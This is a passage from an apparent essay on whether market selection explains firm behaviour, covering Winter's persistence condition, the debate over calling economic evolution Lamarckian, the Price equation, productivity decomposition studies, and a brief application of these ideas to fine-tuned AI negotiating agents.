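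But the market need not settle down once only profit-maximizing firms are left. Suppose some firms burn coal and others burn oil, and each uses its fuel as profitably as possible. While coal is cheap, the coal-burning firms earn more and expand. This bids up the price of coal until the oil-burning firms have the advantage and grow. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had warned in 1982 that changes in market conditions can reorder firms' rules by profitability in this way. Blume and Easley constructed examples in which prices respond so strongly to output that the market cycles forever or behaves chaotically. Consumers end up worse off than standard theory predicts, and in one example the economy produces less than it could with the same resources. So even if Friedman is right about which firms survive, he may be wrong to use standard theory to describe their market.

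Friedman's argument still fails if firms can raise money from investors. If all investors have correct expectations, they never fund a firm that fails to maximize profits, so no such firm operates and there are none for selection to eliminate. If investors disagree, those who are wrong about which firms are profitable may keep funding bad ones, and Blume and Easley give examples in which these investors grow richer. Friedman had mentioned outside money as an exception, and in these examples the exception can last indefinitely.

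### Winter's two conditions

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) asked what selection would need to produce the behaviour that Friedman assumed. The two conditions that matter most for the dispute about design are that profit must lead to growth and that a firm must keep the rule that earned the profit.

The growth condition can fail even when nobody makes a mistake about production. In Blume and Easley's model, one owner might have a firm that returns 10% a year but be impatient, valuing spending next year at only 0.90 of spending now. Another might have a firm that returns 6% and value next year's spending at 0.95. Survival depends on the gross return multiplied by this patience factor, which gives 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 for the first owner and 1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007 for the second. If both returns stayed at these levels, the second firm would take over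 the market despite its lower return, because its owner puts more of his earnings back into it.

The other condition is persistence, meaning that a firm must keep the trait the market rewarded long enough for the reward to spread it. Garcia Gojon reports that Winter criticized Alchian for failing to distinguish actions from rules of action. Hiring two workers per machine this year is an action. A rule determines what the firm does in each set of conditions it might meet. Profits depend on actions, but a firm that has to respond to changing prices can't just repeat an action, so if it keeps anything from one year to the next, it keeps a rule.

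The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose one firm always uses two workers per machine, while another uses two when wages are high and three when they are low. As long as wages stay high, the two firms act alike and earn the same profits, so selection cannot favour either. When wages fall, the first firm has the wrong workforce even though it has survived years of competition. Its survival was evidence only that two workers per machine was the right number when wages were high.

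Friedman's argument has the same gap. He was right that a firm prospers whenever it happens to behave as a well-informed maximizer would. But if it behaved that way by chance, there is no reason to expect the same behaviour next year, when the firm will be larger and may do something quite different.

### Firms that redraw their rules

An example shows how much depends on persistence. Suppose a trade has 1,024 firms, each with £1 million of capital, and two possible staffing rules, lean and heavy. A firm's capital grows by 20% a year under the lean rule and shrinks by 10% a year under the heavy rule. Firms reinvest everything they earn, so Winter's growth condition holds perfectly. Each firm picks its first rule by tossing a coin.

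If the firms then keep their rules, the share of capital under the lean rule after *t* years is

1.2*ᵗ* / (1.2*ᵗ* + 0.9*ᵗ*).

This comes to 57% after one year, 81% after five and 95% after ten. Selection works just as Alchian expected.

Now suppose that every firm tosses the coin again each January. Lean firms still grow by 20% a year and heavy firms still shrink by 10%, so the market rewards the lean rule every year. By December lean firms hold about 57% of the capital. But a firm that has just grown is no more likely than any other to draw the lean rule again, so the lean share returns to about 50% each January.

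The firms become very unequal. After ten years, about one will have drawn the lean rule every time and have £6.2 million, and about one will have drawn the heavy rule every time and have £350,000. The largest firm's ten correct decisions in a row were luck, and its chance of making the right one next January is still one half. Selection has not made the lean rule more common. The trade's total capital therefore keeps growing by about 5% a year, whereas if firms kept their rules, the growth rate would climb towards 20%.

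Most real firms fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *s* be the chance that a firm keeps its rule in January instead of tossing the coin again. If *x* is the lean share of capital at the start of one year, the expected share at the start of the next is roughly

*s* · 1.2*x* / (0.9 + 0.3*x*) + (1 − *s*)/2.

The first term is the capital that has grown under the lean rule and stays there, and the second is half of the capital whose owners toss again. Repeating this calculation until the share stops changing gives the following results.

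| Chance of keeping the rule each year | Lean share of capital in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% |

A firm that keeps its rule with a probability of 90% changes it about once every twenty years, because half of its coin tosses give it the rule it already had. Even this rate of change permanently leaves a sixth of the trade's capital under the worse rule. The persistence needed for selection to work also depends on the size of the rewards. If lean firms grew by 2% a year and heavy firms shrank by 1%, lean firms would hold only 57% of the capital at the same 90% probability.

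Of all the objections from design, this one does the most harm to selection arguments. Penrose stressed that managers choose what their firms do, but selection can act on a choice that lasts for decades as well as it can on an inherited instinct. The problem is frequent redesign, whether or not the designers know what they are doing. Blind choices, as in the example, erase each year's selection. If the designers are good and choose the lean rule 90% of the time, the lean share is 90% every January because of their foresight, and selection in earlier years has contributed nothing to it.

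Garcia Gojon's model shows how hard it is for selection to work without persistence. Two firms each choose at random among nine combinations of inputs and outputs, and both earn the maximum profit in 11% of cases. The model then replaces unprofitable firms with new ones that choose at random, while survivors repeat their earlier choices. In the long run, the share of cases with maximum profits rises to 16%. Garcia Gojon concludes that selection does not produce what standard theory predicts, but points out that behaviour is no longer purely random once survivors repeat their choices. If both firms had kept choosing afresh, the figure would have stayed at 11%. The 16% figure is also low in large part because selection in the model is weak. A firm that merely breaks even lasts forever and no firm ever grows, so Winter's growth condition fails completely.

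A defender of selection can make two replies to the problem of redesign. The first is that firms usually keep a successful rule and look for another when they are losing money, rather than redesigning themselves on a fixed date whatever their results. Suppose that in the example lean firms keep their rule, and only heavy firms toss the coin again each January. After three years the lean rule governs 97% of the capital, compared with 70% if nobody ever changes. The search is still blind, since each toss is as likely to give the worse rule as the better one, but the lean firms' success protects their rule from redesign. This reply depends on profits being a good guide to the quality of a rule. If luck has a large effect on profits, firms will abandon good rules after a bad year and keep bad ones after a good year, which is close to what Alchian feared about trial and error.

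The other reply is that firms may differ persistently in how they redesign themselves. Suppose half the firms have a planning office that picks the lean rule 80% of the time, while the rest go on tossing coins. Every firm chooses its staffing rule again each year, so only the planning offices persist. Firms with a planning office grow by 14% a year on average and the others by 5%, so after ten years the share of the trade's capital held by firms with planning offices has risen from half to about 69%. The share held by firms using the lean rule rises only from 65% to 71%, so an economist who looked only at staffing would hardly notice the change. Selection can still spread a habit of choosing well in a trade where no particular choice lasts, though it takes longer.

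## The charge that economic selection is Lamarckian

People often call the evolution of firms "Lamarckian" because firms can pass on what they have learned. The term comes from the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, who published *Zoological Philosophy* in 1809. In the usual illustration, giraffes stretch to reach high leaves, their necks grow longer, and their calves inherit the longer necks. Nearly all biologists now reject this because they know of no mechanism by which a change in an animal's body could alter its genes to match. But something similar seems to happen in business every day. A manager discovers that two workers per machine are enough and writes this into the company's procedures, and the next factory opens with two per machine.

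Critics who call economic selection Lamarckian argue that selection arguments don't suit firms because firms, unlike organisms, pass on traits they acquire. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) list many social scientists who have called social or economic evolution Lamarckian, including Jack Hirshleifer, Herbert Simon and Friedrich Hayek. Hodgson and Knudsen complain that such writers often didn't make clear what they meant by the word or whether they thought it ruled out a Darwinian explanation.

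### Routines and search

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave the word a more definite meaning in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls how they came to write it. He had tested Friedman's argument with models of whole industries, but he had chosen the firms' rules mainly to keep the mathematics simple. At the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Simon, Richard Cyert and James March were studying how large companies make decisions. They found that companies mostly followed standard operating procedures instead of working out the best inputs, output and price case by case. The Carnegie group had little to say about what this meant for an industry, so Winter wondered what would happen in an evolutionary model with firms like the ones they had observed.

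The resulting theory was built on routines, a firm's learned, repeatable ways of doing things, such as staffing a machine or setting a price. Firms deliberately design many of their routines, as Winter points out, but people who repeat an action often enough come to do it automatically, whether or not anyone thought hard about it at the start.

In Nelson and Winter's models, a firm keeps its routines as long as it earns enough. If its profits fall too low, it searches for better routines by varying its present methods or copying another firm, and it switches if it finds something better. Profitable firms also grow faster, so an industry can improve through search and selection at the same time.

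Nelson and Winter called economic selection Lamarckian because firms pass on traits they have acquired and because new variants tend to appear when firms are in trouble. But a search prompted by losses can still be blind, as when shrinking firms toss a coin again each January to choose their methods. The search is directed if firms compare methods before switching, as in an A/B test, and their test favors the same methods as the market does.

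### Four uses of one word

Hodgson and Knudsen take three meanings of "Lamarckism" from the philosopher John Wilkins. One is the inheritance of acquired traits. This idea was not original to Lamarck, but he believed in a strong version of it, in which offspring inherit everything their parents gained or lost because of their surroundings. Another is a tendency for evolution to produce increasingly complex forms. Herbert Spencer took this up, but few people now mean this by "Lamarckian", and it has no bearing on why firms have the staffing levels they do.

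The remaining meaning of "Lamarckian" is that will, choice and anticipation drive evolution. Lamarck did not emphasise will. The association comes from Georges Cuvier, a rival naturalist hostile to his theory.

Only the first of these meanings is about inheritance. A giraffe might stretch its neck on purpose and still have ordinary calves, or its neck might lengthen without effort and its calves inherit the change. Calling firms Lamarckian because managers plan ahead therefore repeats Penrose's objection, and the same replies apply. Hodgson and Knudsen add that Darwinians have never denied that animals choose and strive for goals, but only insist that intentions have causes too. Darwin also thought that acquired traits could be inherited.

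Scholars of organisations also use "Lamarckian" for any change that a firm makes during its life. They describe a dispute between "Darwinians", who think that organisations rarely change their routines and that industries change mainly because some organisations disappear, and "Lamarckians", who think that organisations adapt. Hodgson and Knudsen object that a firm that changes its own routines has not passed anything on to another firm, so this is not inheritance of any kind. They are right about the word, but the dispute still matters a great deal for selection arguments, because frequent redesign makes routines less persistent whether or not a firm has successors.

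### Inheritance and contagion

Even in the charge's first meaning, passing on something acquired is not enough to make inheritance Lamarckian. Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Agreeing on generalised Darwinism*, give the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes some to another dog. The fleas are acquired and passed on, but no biologist would call this Lamarckian inheritance. The philosopher David Hull made the underlying point in 1982, arguing that the spread of ideas is more like an infection than like the inheritance of acquired traits.

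To separate the two, Hodgson and Knudsen use the distinction between genotype and phenotype. The genotype is the set of inherited instructions, and the phenotype is the traits and behaviour that develop from them in a particular environment. Fleas change the second dog's phenotype and leave its genotype alone. Lamarckian inheritance has to follow a longer path:

G₁ → P₁ → G₁′ → G₂.

In a Lamarckian account, a giraffe's genes (G₁) and its surroundings produce a long neck (P₁). The long neck then strengthens the instructions for growing long necks (G₁′), and the calf inherits the strengthened instructions (G₂). Calves also inherit their parents' instructions in ordinary inheritance, so only the step from P₁ to G₁′ is specific to Lamarckism. Whether that step has occurred depends on what counts as the genotype.

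Economists who call firms Lamarckian have rarely separated genotype from phenotype. According to Hodgson and Knudsen, early versions of Nelson and Winter's theory used "routine" for both the instruction that a firm passed on and the behaviour that resulted from it. Hodgson and Knudsen prefer to treat habits and routines as dispositions, which makes them the genotype, and to treat what people and firms do as the phenotype. A hotel, for example, has a routine for evacuating its guests even if it never has a fire.

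Behaviour can spread by contagion, without anyone acquiring a new disposition. Laughter spreads around a room this way, because everyone there could already laugh. A fashion, by contrast, may change what people are disposed to wear for years. Similarly, a firm that halts hiring for a month because its rivals have panicked is reacting by contagion, but a firm that adopts a rival's rule about how many workers each machine needs has acquired a disposition that it can keep and pass on.

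### Planet Lamarck

Hodgson and Knudsen then ask what Lamarckian inheritance would require if it existed. They imagine evolutionary economists and organisation theorists landing on a planet where each generation of giraffe-like animals has longer necks than the last. The process reminds the visitors of their own models of learning, in which each stage starts with the knowledge gained by the end of the previous one, so they name the planet Lamarck.

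Biologists on Earth read their report and find it hard to believe. A calf that started where its mother left off would have a neck as long as hers and would not fit in her womb. It would also be born with her rheumatism and failing eyesight. For the report to be true, the calf would have to inherit a stronger tendency to grow a long neck, rather than the neck itself, and something would have to keep it from inheriting her ailments.

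Inherited damage is the more serious difficulty, because most accidental changes to a body are injuries, and a species that passed on all of them would get worse. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that only natural selection could explain why a species passes on improvements and filters out injuries, so a Lamarckian process would still depend on a Darwinian one. They quote Richard Dawkins's remark that the Lamarckian theory can explain adaptive improvement only by "riding on the back of the Darwinian theory."

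Lamarckian inheritance would also have to translate an acquired trait back into instructions. A long neck would have to alter the genes for long necks and no others, because a mistake might produce larger feet instead. Hodgson and Knudsen say the environment would have to behave like an expert software redesigner who understood which instructions to keep and which to change. They think this is very unlikely in nature.

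Firms, however, employ experts who can redesign them. Suppose a bakery opens a second shop. If it copies everything about the first, the new shop gets the recipes that sell well and also the ordering system that wastes flour. A competent manager replaces the ordering system first, so her foresight separates what is worth copying from what is harmful. Hodgson and Knudsen could answer that her competence came from earlier trials, as Stein and Lipton do about heuristics. But someone predicting what the bakery's next five shops will be like can take her competence as given.

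If the manager can't tell which of the first shop's peculiarities help and which do harm, the second shop inherits some of both, and differences in sales have to determine which ones last. So the Planet Lamarck argument gives good reason to think that any process that reliably passes on improvements needs selection somewhere in its history. But it gives good reason to expect market selection to separate the good traits from the bad today only where foresight is poor.

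Hodgson and Knudsen also warn that inheriting too much recent experience could be harmful. A genotype contains instructions that worked in many past environments, and most of these instructions are not in use at any given time. If recent experience could easily rewrite the genotype, many of them would be lost. A bank that rewrote its lending rules after every good year might delete the rules that helped it survive the last recession.

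### Do habits and routines fit the label?

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that the label "Lamarckian" describes social life badly. Unlike a gene, a habit can't be copied directly from one person to another. An apprentice sees what a carpenter does, repeats it, and gradually forms a habit of her own.

Suppose the carpenter has found a better way to cut a joint, and practice has made it a habit. His behaviour has changed his disposition, which is the Lamarckian step from P₁ to G₁′. But the apprentice copies what she sees, so she would have learned the same method if he had discovered it that morning and forgotten it by evening. Hodgson and Knudsen call the change in his habit a "causal cul-de-sac" because it plays no part in what she learns. They say the same of a firm's routines, which rest on the habits of its staff.

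This ingenious argument considers only one act of copying. If the carpenter forgets the method by the evening, only one apprentice learns it, whereas every apprentice he trains for the next twenty years can learn it if it becomes a habit. Likewise, rivals need time to notice that a firm does well with two workers per machine, and they will have that time only if the firm keeps doing it. Hodgson and Knudsen concede that the habit, the supposed cul-de-sac, preserves the capacity to repeat the behaviour, and without that capacity there may be nothing left to copy.

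Firms can also copy instructions directly. Suppose a company revises its staffing manual (G₁) after studying a factory's performance (P₁), then sends the revised manual (G₁′) to a new factory, whose copy is G₂. Hodgson and Knudsen say that passing on a written procedure is simply the inheritance of a genotype. That is true of the step from G₁′ to G₂, but it leaves out that the company revised the manual because of P₁. Hodgson and Knudsen themselves accept that a firm's performance can change its routines, as it does in Nelson and Winter's models. So "Lamarckian" seems a fair description of this company, even if not of the carpenter.

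### The quarrel about the label

Nelson (2007) addressed the distinction between genotype and phenotype in a comment on Hodgson and Knudsen's article, published in the same journal. In 2011 the economist Pavel Pelikan wrote in that journal that most evolutionary economists seemed to agree that economic evolution is partly Lamarckian, and that he found Hodgson and Knudsen's dissent hard to understand. He also thought their emphasis on replication, the copying of instructions from one firm or person to another, made their theory of little use in the social sciences.

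Hodgson and Knudsen replied that Pelikan had misread them. They had always admitted that what firms and people do can change their routines and habits, and they considered the word "Lamarckian" misleading rather than strictly wrong. They also thought Pelikan was describing replication under other names when he wrote of rules that people imitate and ideas that spread from one mind to another. They report an email in which he explained that he had wanted to distance himself from them for the sake of "selling" Darwinism to economists. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, Hodgson makes the same correction to Alex Mesoudi, who had described their view of cultural evolution as strictly non-Lamarckian.

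The two sides were closer than their language suggests. Both thought that experience changes a firm's instructions, that other firms can acquire the changed instructions, and that selection also operates. They disagreed about whether to use a biological term for a process that lacks some features of the imagined biological one. One of Hodgson and Knudsen's supporting points is especially weak because it concerns the words economists use, not how firms change. They searched 121 economics journals and found 66 articles containing "Lamarckism" or "Lamarckian", against 1,522 containing "Darwinism" or "Darwinian".

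Some social scientists would drop both labels, "Darwinian" and "Lamarckian". They point out that biologists now study several kinds of inheritance that don't depend on changes to genes, so biology is no longer purely Darwinian and no longer contrasts neatly with society. Hodgson and Knudsen mention one possible example, the transfer of acquired immunities from mother to child, and say their argument doesn't depend on whether it is real. That seems correct, since whether selection explains staffing levels depends on what happens in firms.

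### Transformation and replacement

A more damaging objection relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's distinction between variational and transformational evolution. Evolution is variational when a population changes because members with some traits survive or multiply more than members with others, and transformational when it changes because the members themselves change. A class of schoolchildren getting taller every year is an example of transformational change, since the children themselves grow.

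*Lost in Translation*, an article in the *American Journal of Economics and Sociology*, applies this distinction to Hodgson and Knudsen's general Darwinism. It argues that variational evolution prevails among organisms and transformational evolution in society, and that Hodgson and Knudsen reconcile the two only by giving words controversial new meanings. It also argues that they must radically restrict the role of natural selection to accommodate transformation.

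In the trade with 100 firms, closures after the wage rise reduced the average from 2.8 workers per machine to about 2.66. If no firm had closed and every firm had cut its workforce by 5%, the average would also have fallen to 2.66, but without selection. Anyone who saw only the averages could mistake selection for adaptation by individual firms, which Alchian called economic "Lysenkoism", or make the opposite mistake.

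The records of individual firms would show the difference. After the closures, 76 firms remain and the leanest still use two workers per machine, whereas after the cuts all 100 remain and the leanest use 1.9. Transformation can therefore take a trade beyond its original range of workers per machine, which closures cannot do.

Transformation, in which firms alter themselves, is also separate from Lamarckian inheritance. If every firm in a trade cuts its workforce, the trade changes without any firm inheriting anything. Alternatively, a few firms might learn to use less labour, pass the method on to their branches, and gradually displace the rest. The branches would inherit an acquired trait, but the trade would still change mainly through selection. To show that selection is unimportant, a critic therefore has to show that most of the change comes from firms altering themselves, not just that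 firms pass on what they learn.

Lewontin's distinction does not settle the matter by itself, because the same change can be transformation at one level and selection at another. When a firm tries four routines and keeps the best, the firm has been transformed, but its routines have undergone selection. One could therefore use a selection argument to predict which routines become common, though not one about which firms survive. How much firms really change is also an open question. Hodgson and Knudsen point to a very large number of case studies in which organisations kept their old routines even when better ones existed, while *Lost in Translation* starts from the opposite assumption, that transformation dominates. The amount of change probably differs between industries and between traits, since a restaurant can change its menu in an afternoon but may need years to change how its kitchen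 works.

### Three cases from AI

The same definition can also apply to AI models. Training adjusts a model's weights, a large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. The weights are a natural candidate for the genotype, and the model's behaviour for the phenotype.

Suppose a company has a model that negotiates purchases and sometimes holds out for a lower price. The company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. It lets the model negotiate many times and rewards it for good deals, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the behaviour behind those deals more likely. The company then copies the new weights into the model's successor. The label "Lamarckian" fits this case very well, because behaviour that the weights already made possible has strengthened the tendency towards that behaviour, and the successor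 receives the strengthened tendency directly. The training procedure even does the back-translation that seemed implausible for giraffes, since it calculates how to change the weights to favour the rewarded behaviour. Other behaviours may change too, because many of them depend on the same weights.

The label fits less well if the company fine-tunes the model on negotiations that people have written. The successor inherits the changed weights, but the change did not come from anything the model did. This is more like editing an animal's genes. A model can also acquire information that it does not pass on. If a customer explains her preferences during a conversation, the model may act on them until the conversation ends, but its weights usually stay the same. A successor built from those weights will not reflect her preferences unless the company uses the conversation for training.

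In another common arrangement, a company trains a model on the outputs of a different model. Even if the first model's weights are secret, training changes the second model's weights so that it behaves similarly. This resembles the carpenter and his apprentice. If the first model bargained hard only because of that day's instructions, the second may still acquire a lasting tendency to bargain hard that the first never had in its weights. The second model has a new disposition, so this is more than contagion, but calling it Lamarckian would mislead, because the first model's own weights need not have changed.

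Hodgson and Knudsen report a rule of thumb from Susan Blackmore's work on memes, Dawkins's name for units of culture that people copy. She held that copying a product could be Lamarckian but copying instructions could not, because changes in the product would not be passed on with the instructions. For AI models, copying the instructions (the weights) can instead be the better example of Lamarckian inheritance, because the model's earlier behaviour may already have changed them.

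The third case is a prompt, the written instructions a model receives when it starts a task. If we are studying agents made up of a model and a prompt, the prompt is part of the genotype. When one firm copies another's prompt word for word, Hull's argument applies, and the copying is inheritance but not Lamarckian inheritance. If the firm being copied had first rewritten its prompt after watching its agent lose money, the full path from G₁ to G₂ would be present, as with the factory manual. If we are studying only the models, the prompt is part of their environment, so copying it changes what a model does but not what its successors inherit.

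### When inherited learning matters for a prediction

Hodgson and Knudsen argue that even if acquired traits were inherited, a Darwinian explanation would still be needed. Buskes (2013) likewise argues that cultural evolution remains essentially Darwinian even with Lamarckian inheritance or guided variation. They are probably right, but a particular prediction about a process can fail even if the process is Darwinian in this broad sense.

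Suppose several companies sell negotiating agents, and we score each agent's toughness from 0 to 100. Tougher agents make better deals and attract more customers, so companies base more of the next generation on them. This selection alone raises the average toughness in the agents' original weights by 2 points per generation. Each company also fine-tunes its agents while they are in use.

If fine-tuning adds 3 points of toughness and successors start from the fine-tuned weights, the average rises by about 5 points per generation instead of 2. The selection argument is then right about the direction of change and wrong only about its speed. Much of the literature on Lamarckism is about cases like this, in which learning and selection favour the same traits.

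Now suppose the companies fine-tune their agents on customers' ratings, and customers give high ratings to pleasant agents that concede too much. Each round of fine-tuning lowers an agent's toughness by 3 points. If successors start from the original weights, each agent softens during use, but the next generation begins 2 points tougher than the last. If successors start from the fine-tuned weights, average toughness falls by about 1 point per generation, even though the market favours tough agents.

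Lamarckian inheritance can therefore reverse the change that a selection argument predicts, as well as speed it up. The charge weakens selection arguments most when what firms or agents learn differs from what the market rewards, and when learning has a larger effect than selection in each generation. If learning is blind, the changes that successors inherit roughly cancel out on average, and selection has more variety to act on.

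## How much change comes from selection and how much from redesign

The average behaviour of firms or agents can change because some grow faster than others, or because individual firms or agents change what they do. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. It applies to any population whose members differ in a trait and grow at different rates, whether they are firms, software agents or organisms.

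### The Price equation

Suppose each firm has a trait *z*, such as its efficiency, and a growth factor *w*, which is its size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start. Write *z̄* and *w̄* for the averages over all firms, counting each firm by its size at the start, and Δ*z* for the change a firm makes in its own trait during the year. The change in the average trait is then

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

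The covariance term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if firms with more of the trait tend to grow faster. The term with Δ*z* is the effect of redesign, which is the average change that firms make in themselves, weighted by each firm's size at the end of the year.

The equation follows from arithmetic alone. The average trait at the end of the year is E[*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)]/*w̄*, and subtracting *z̄* leaves the two terms. The equation therefore holds for every population, but it can't explain why any firm grew or changed.

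Suppose Firm A and Firm B are the same size, with efficiencies of 10 and 20. During the year, A stays the same size while B grows by half, so their growth factors are 1.0 and 1.5. Firm A also redesigns itself and raises its efficiency to 14. The covariance of growth and efficiency is 1.25, and dividing by the average growth factor, also 1.25, gives a selection effect of 1.0. Firm A has gained 4 points and accounts for 40% of the firms' combined size by the end of the year, so the redesign effect is 1.6. The two effects together raise average efficiency by 2.6, from 15 to 17.6.

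If A had copied B fully, redesign would have added 4.0 instead of 1.6, and both firms would have ended the year at 20. With both firms at the same level, selection would have added nothing the next year, even if one had grown much faster.

Partial copying weakens selection too. Suppose each extra point of efficiency adds 0.05 to a firm's growth factor, which fits both firms in the example. If A had stayed at 10, selection would add about 0.9 to average efficiency in the following year. With A at 14, it adds only about 0.3. But redesign can strengthen selection. If B had made the 4-point improvement instead, the gap would have widened, and selection would add about 1.7.

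### What productivity data show

Economists have used similar calculations since the early 1990s to find out why industries become more productive. They divide the growth in an industry's average productivity into improvements within firms or plants, shifts of business between them, and the effect of entry and exit.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, studied American factories between 1977 and 1987. They measured each plant's productivity as its output relative to a weighted combination of its labour, capital and materials. In the average industry, productivity rose by about 10% over the decade. They divided up this increase in two ways. The first weighted each plant's improvement by its share of output at the start of the decade, and the second by the average of its starting and ending shares.

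| Source of productivity growth, 1977–87 | Using starting shares | Using average shares |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement within plants | 48% | 65% |
| Shifts between plants | −8% | 10% |
| Cross term | 34% | – |
| Entry and exit | 26% | 25% |

The cross term is positive when plants that improve also gain market share. In the example with two firms it is −0.4, because the firm that improved lost share. Price's equation weights each firm's change by its final size, which includes the cross term in redesign. By this method, improvements within plants account for 82% of the growth in American manufacturing. Redesign's share could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 82% for the same plants over the same decade, depending on how much of the cross term we count as redesign.

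Average shares are less sensitive to errors in the data, which is one reason to prefer them. If the census overstates a plant's output in 1987, the plant will seem to have gained both productivity and market share, which creates a false cross term. But Foster and colleagues point out that cross terms can also be real. Between 1980 and 1985, the average American steelworker's plant shrank from 7,000 employees to 4,000, and large gains in productivity followed. When economists weight plants by hours worked, as they often do in studies of output per hour, a plant that improves by shedding workers produces a real negative cross term.

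The results also depend on the business cycle. Between 1977 and the slump year of 1982, improvements within plants accounted for −9% of productivity growth using starting shares and 49% using average shares. In the recovery over the next five years, the figures were 52% and 78%. Entry and exit accounted for 14% of growth in the recovery, but about a third between 1987 and 1992.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (2006), found that virtually all the growth in retail output per worker in the 1990s came from more productive new shops displacing much less productive ones. They also found that the productivity gap between closing shops owned by single-shop firms and new shops owned by large national chains contributed disproportionately to this growth.

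### The dispute about entry and exit

Melitz and Polanec (2015) argue in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit* that the older methods give new firms too much credit when productivity is rising. Suppose every firm becomes 10% more productive, while a fifth close and are replaced by new firms exactly as productive as the rest. This turnover doesn't change average productivity, but both older methods attribute 2 of the 10 percentage points of growth to it because they compare the new firms with an average that includes earlier years' productivity.

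Melitz and Polanec instead compare new firms with surviving firms in the final year, and closed firms with surviving firms in the starting year. For the survivors, they separate the change in unweighted average productivity from the change in how strongly market share goes with productivity. They applied all three methods to Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, when the economy was growing fast after market reforms. The table gives the sources of growth in output per worker in hundredths of a natural logarithm, which are close to percentages for small changes.

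| Source of growth in Slovenia | Average shares | Starting shares | Melitz and Polanec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement within surviving firms | 30.9 | 31.6 | 32.9 |
| Shifts between surviving firms | 3.7 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Cross term | – | −1.3 | – |
| Entry | 4.1 | 9.9 | −2.3 |
| Exit | 11.6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Total | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The new firms were more productive than the average firm of 1995 but less productive than the surviving firms of 2000. The method based on starting shares therefore makes entry look like an important source of growth, while Melitz and Polanec find that entry slightly lowered the average. All three methods attribute between 61% and 65% of the total to improvements within surviving firms, so for this period they disagree mainly about how much each kind of selection contributed to the rest.

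Melitz and Polanec's reasoning about new firms convincingly describes which firms raised or lowered the average. They also interpret the survivors' contribution as the growth that would have occurred without entry or exit. This is harder to accept, because surviving firms may have improved in response to the threat from new rivals, and we can't identify that effect by dividing up the total.

More recent work suggests that the balance varies between countries and over time. Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026) found that improvements within large firms dominated productivity growth in Japan through the 2000s, but shifts of resources between firms have become increasingly important since the 2010s. Exit lowered average productivity in Japan, and nearly half of this effect came from productive firms that disappeared through mergers. *Firm-level productivity dynamics in Iceland* (Mosiashvili and Jin, 2025),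 by contrast, found that exits raised productivity growth considerably, although many unproductive service firms survive because they face little foreign competition. *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics* (Cherniwchan and Najjar, 2026) shows that applying these decomposition methods to a sample of firms, as is standard practice, biases the results and meaningfully affects conclusions about India.

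The share of change that comes from selection varies between industries. In American and Slovenian manufacturing, improvements within firms and plants seem to have contributed at least half of productivity growth over the longer periods, which favours Penrose's emphasis on what managers do. In American retailing, almost all productivity growth came from some shops replacing others, as Alchian would have expected. The studies that Foster and colleagues review also support a premise of the selection argument, since they find that plants that are highly productive for their industry tend to remain so and that unproductive plants are more likely to close.

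### Why change within a firm need not involve foresight

Improvement within firms includes every gain in a surviving firm, whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure how well managers foresee what will work.

Suppose 100 firms each try one change to their methods, chosen blindly. Half the changes raise efficiency by 2 points and half lower it by 2 points, and the firms undo the ones that lower it. Average efficiency rises by 1 point. If the managers had been able to choose a good change 90% of the time, it would have risen by 1.8 points. Both gains count as improvement within firms, although in the first case nobody foresaw which changes would work. To tell the two cases apart, an economist would need a record of the changes that firms tried and abandoned, which a census of factories does not contain.

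Some measured improvement may not come from a change of methods. A steel mill that runs at half capacity in a slump looks unproductive, then seems to improve when orders return. Foster and colleagues warn that such changes distort the five-year figures. They also report that large gains in a plant's productivity tend to partly reverse, which suggests that some of each gain is luck or error. In another study they cite, plants that had adopted advanced technologies were more likely to be highly productive, but adoption was only weakly related to changes in productivity. Perhaps this is mainly because plants that were already productive were more likely to adopt the technologies.

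Foresight can also contribute to changes that the data classify as selection. A national chain that opens a shop has usually considered whether it will be profitable and designed it to resemble others that are. In the retail data, the new shop counts as entry. If economists counted firms instead of shops, its contribution would count as change within the chain. Similarly, a company might have two equally large factories, with efficiencies of 10 and 20, and close the less efficient one. This counts as exit in data on factories, but as an improvement from 15 to 20 within the company in data on companies.

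### A model with selection, learning and search

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a preprint dated 20 November 2026, Lo and Zhao compare how fast a population adapts with selection alone and with different kinds of redesign. They had AI agents in mind, but the model is general. They disclose that AI models helped derive several of the mathematical results.

A lineage in the model is like a chain of shops. Each season, every shop stocks either umbrellas or sun hats. If the season is wet, *m* new shops replace each shop that stocked umbrellas, and the shops with sun hats close. In a dry season the reverse happens. A chain that stocked only umbrellas would grow fastest in wet seasons but disappear in the first dry one. In the long run, a chain grows fastest if *f*, the fraction of its shops that stock umbrellas, equals *p*, the chance of a wet season. If 60% of seasons are wet, that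 means 60% of its shops stock umbrellas.

Any other mix costs the chain some growth. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret and show that it equals

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is 0.60 and *f* is 0.40, *R* is about 0.081, so the chain grows about 8% less each generation than it could. For small errors, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between *f* and *p*, so closing nine tenths of the gap reduces regret to about 1% of its original value.

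In the main example, the chance of a wet season has just risen permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One shop in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage that already uses the new best mix, and the rest belong to a lineage that still uses the old one. Selection operates under all three mechanisms being compared.

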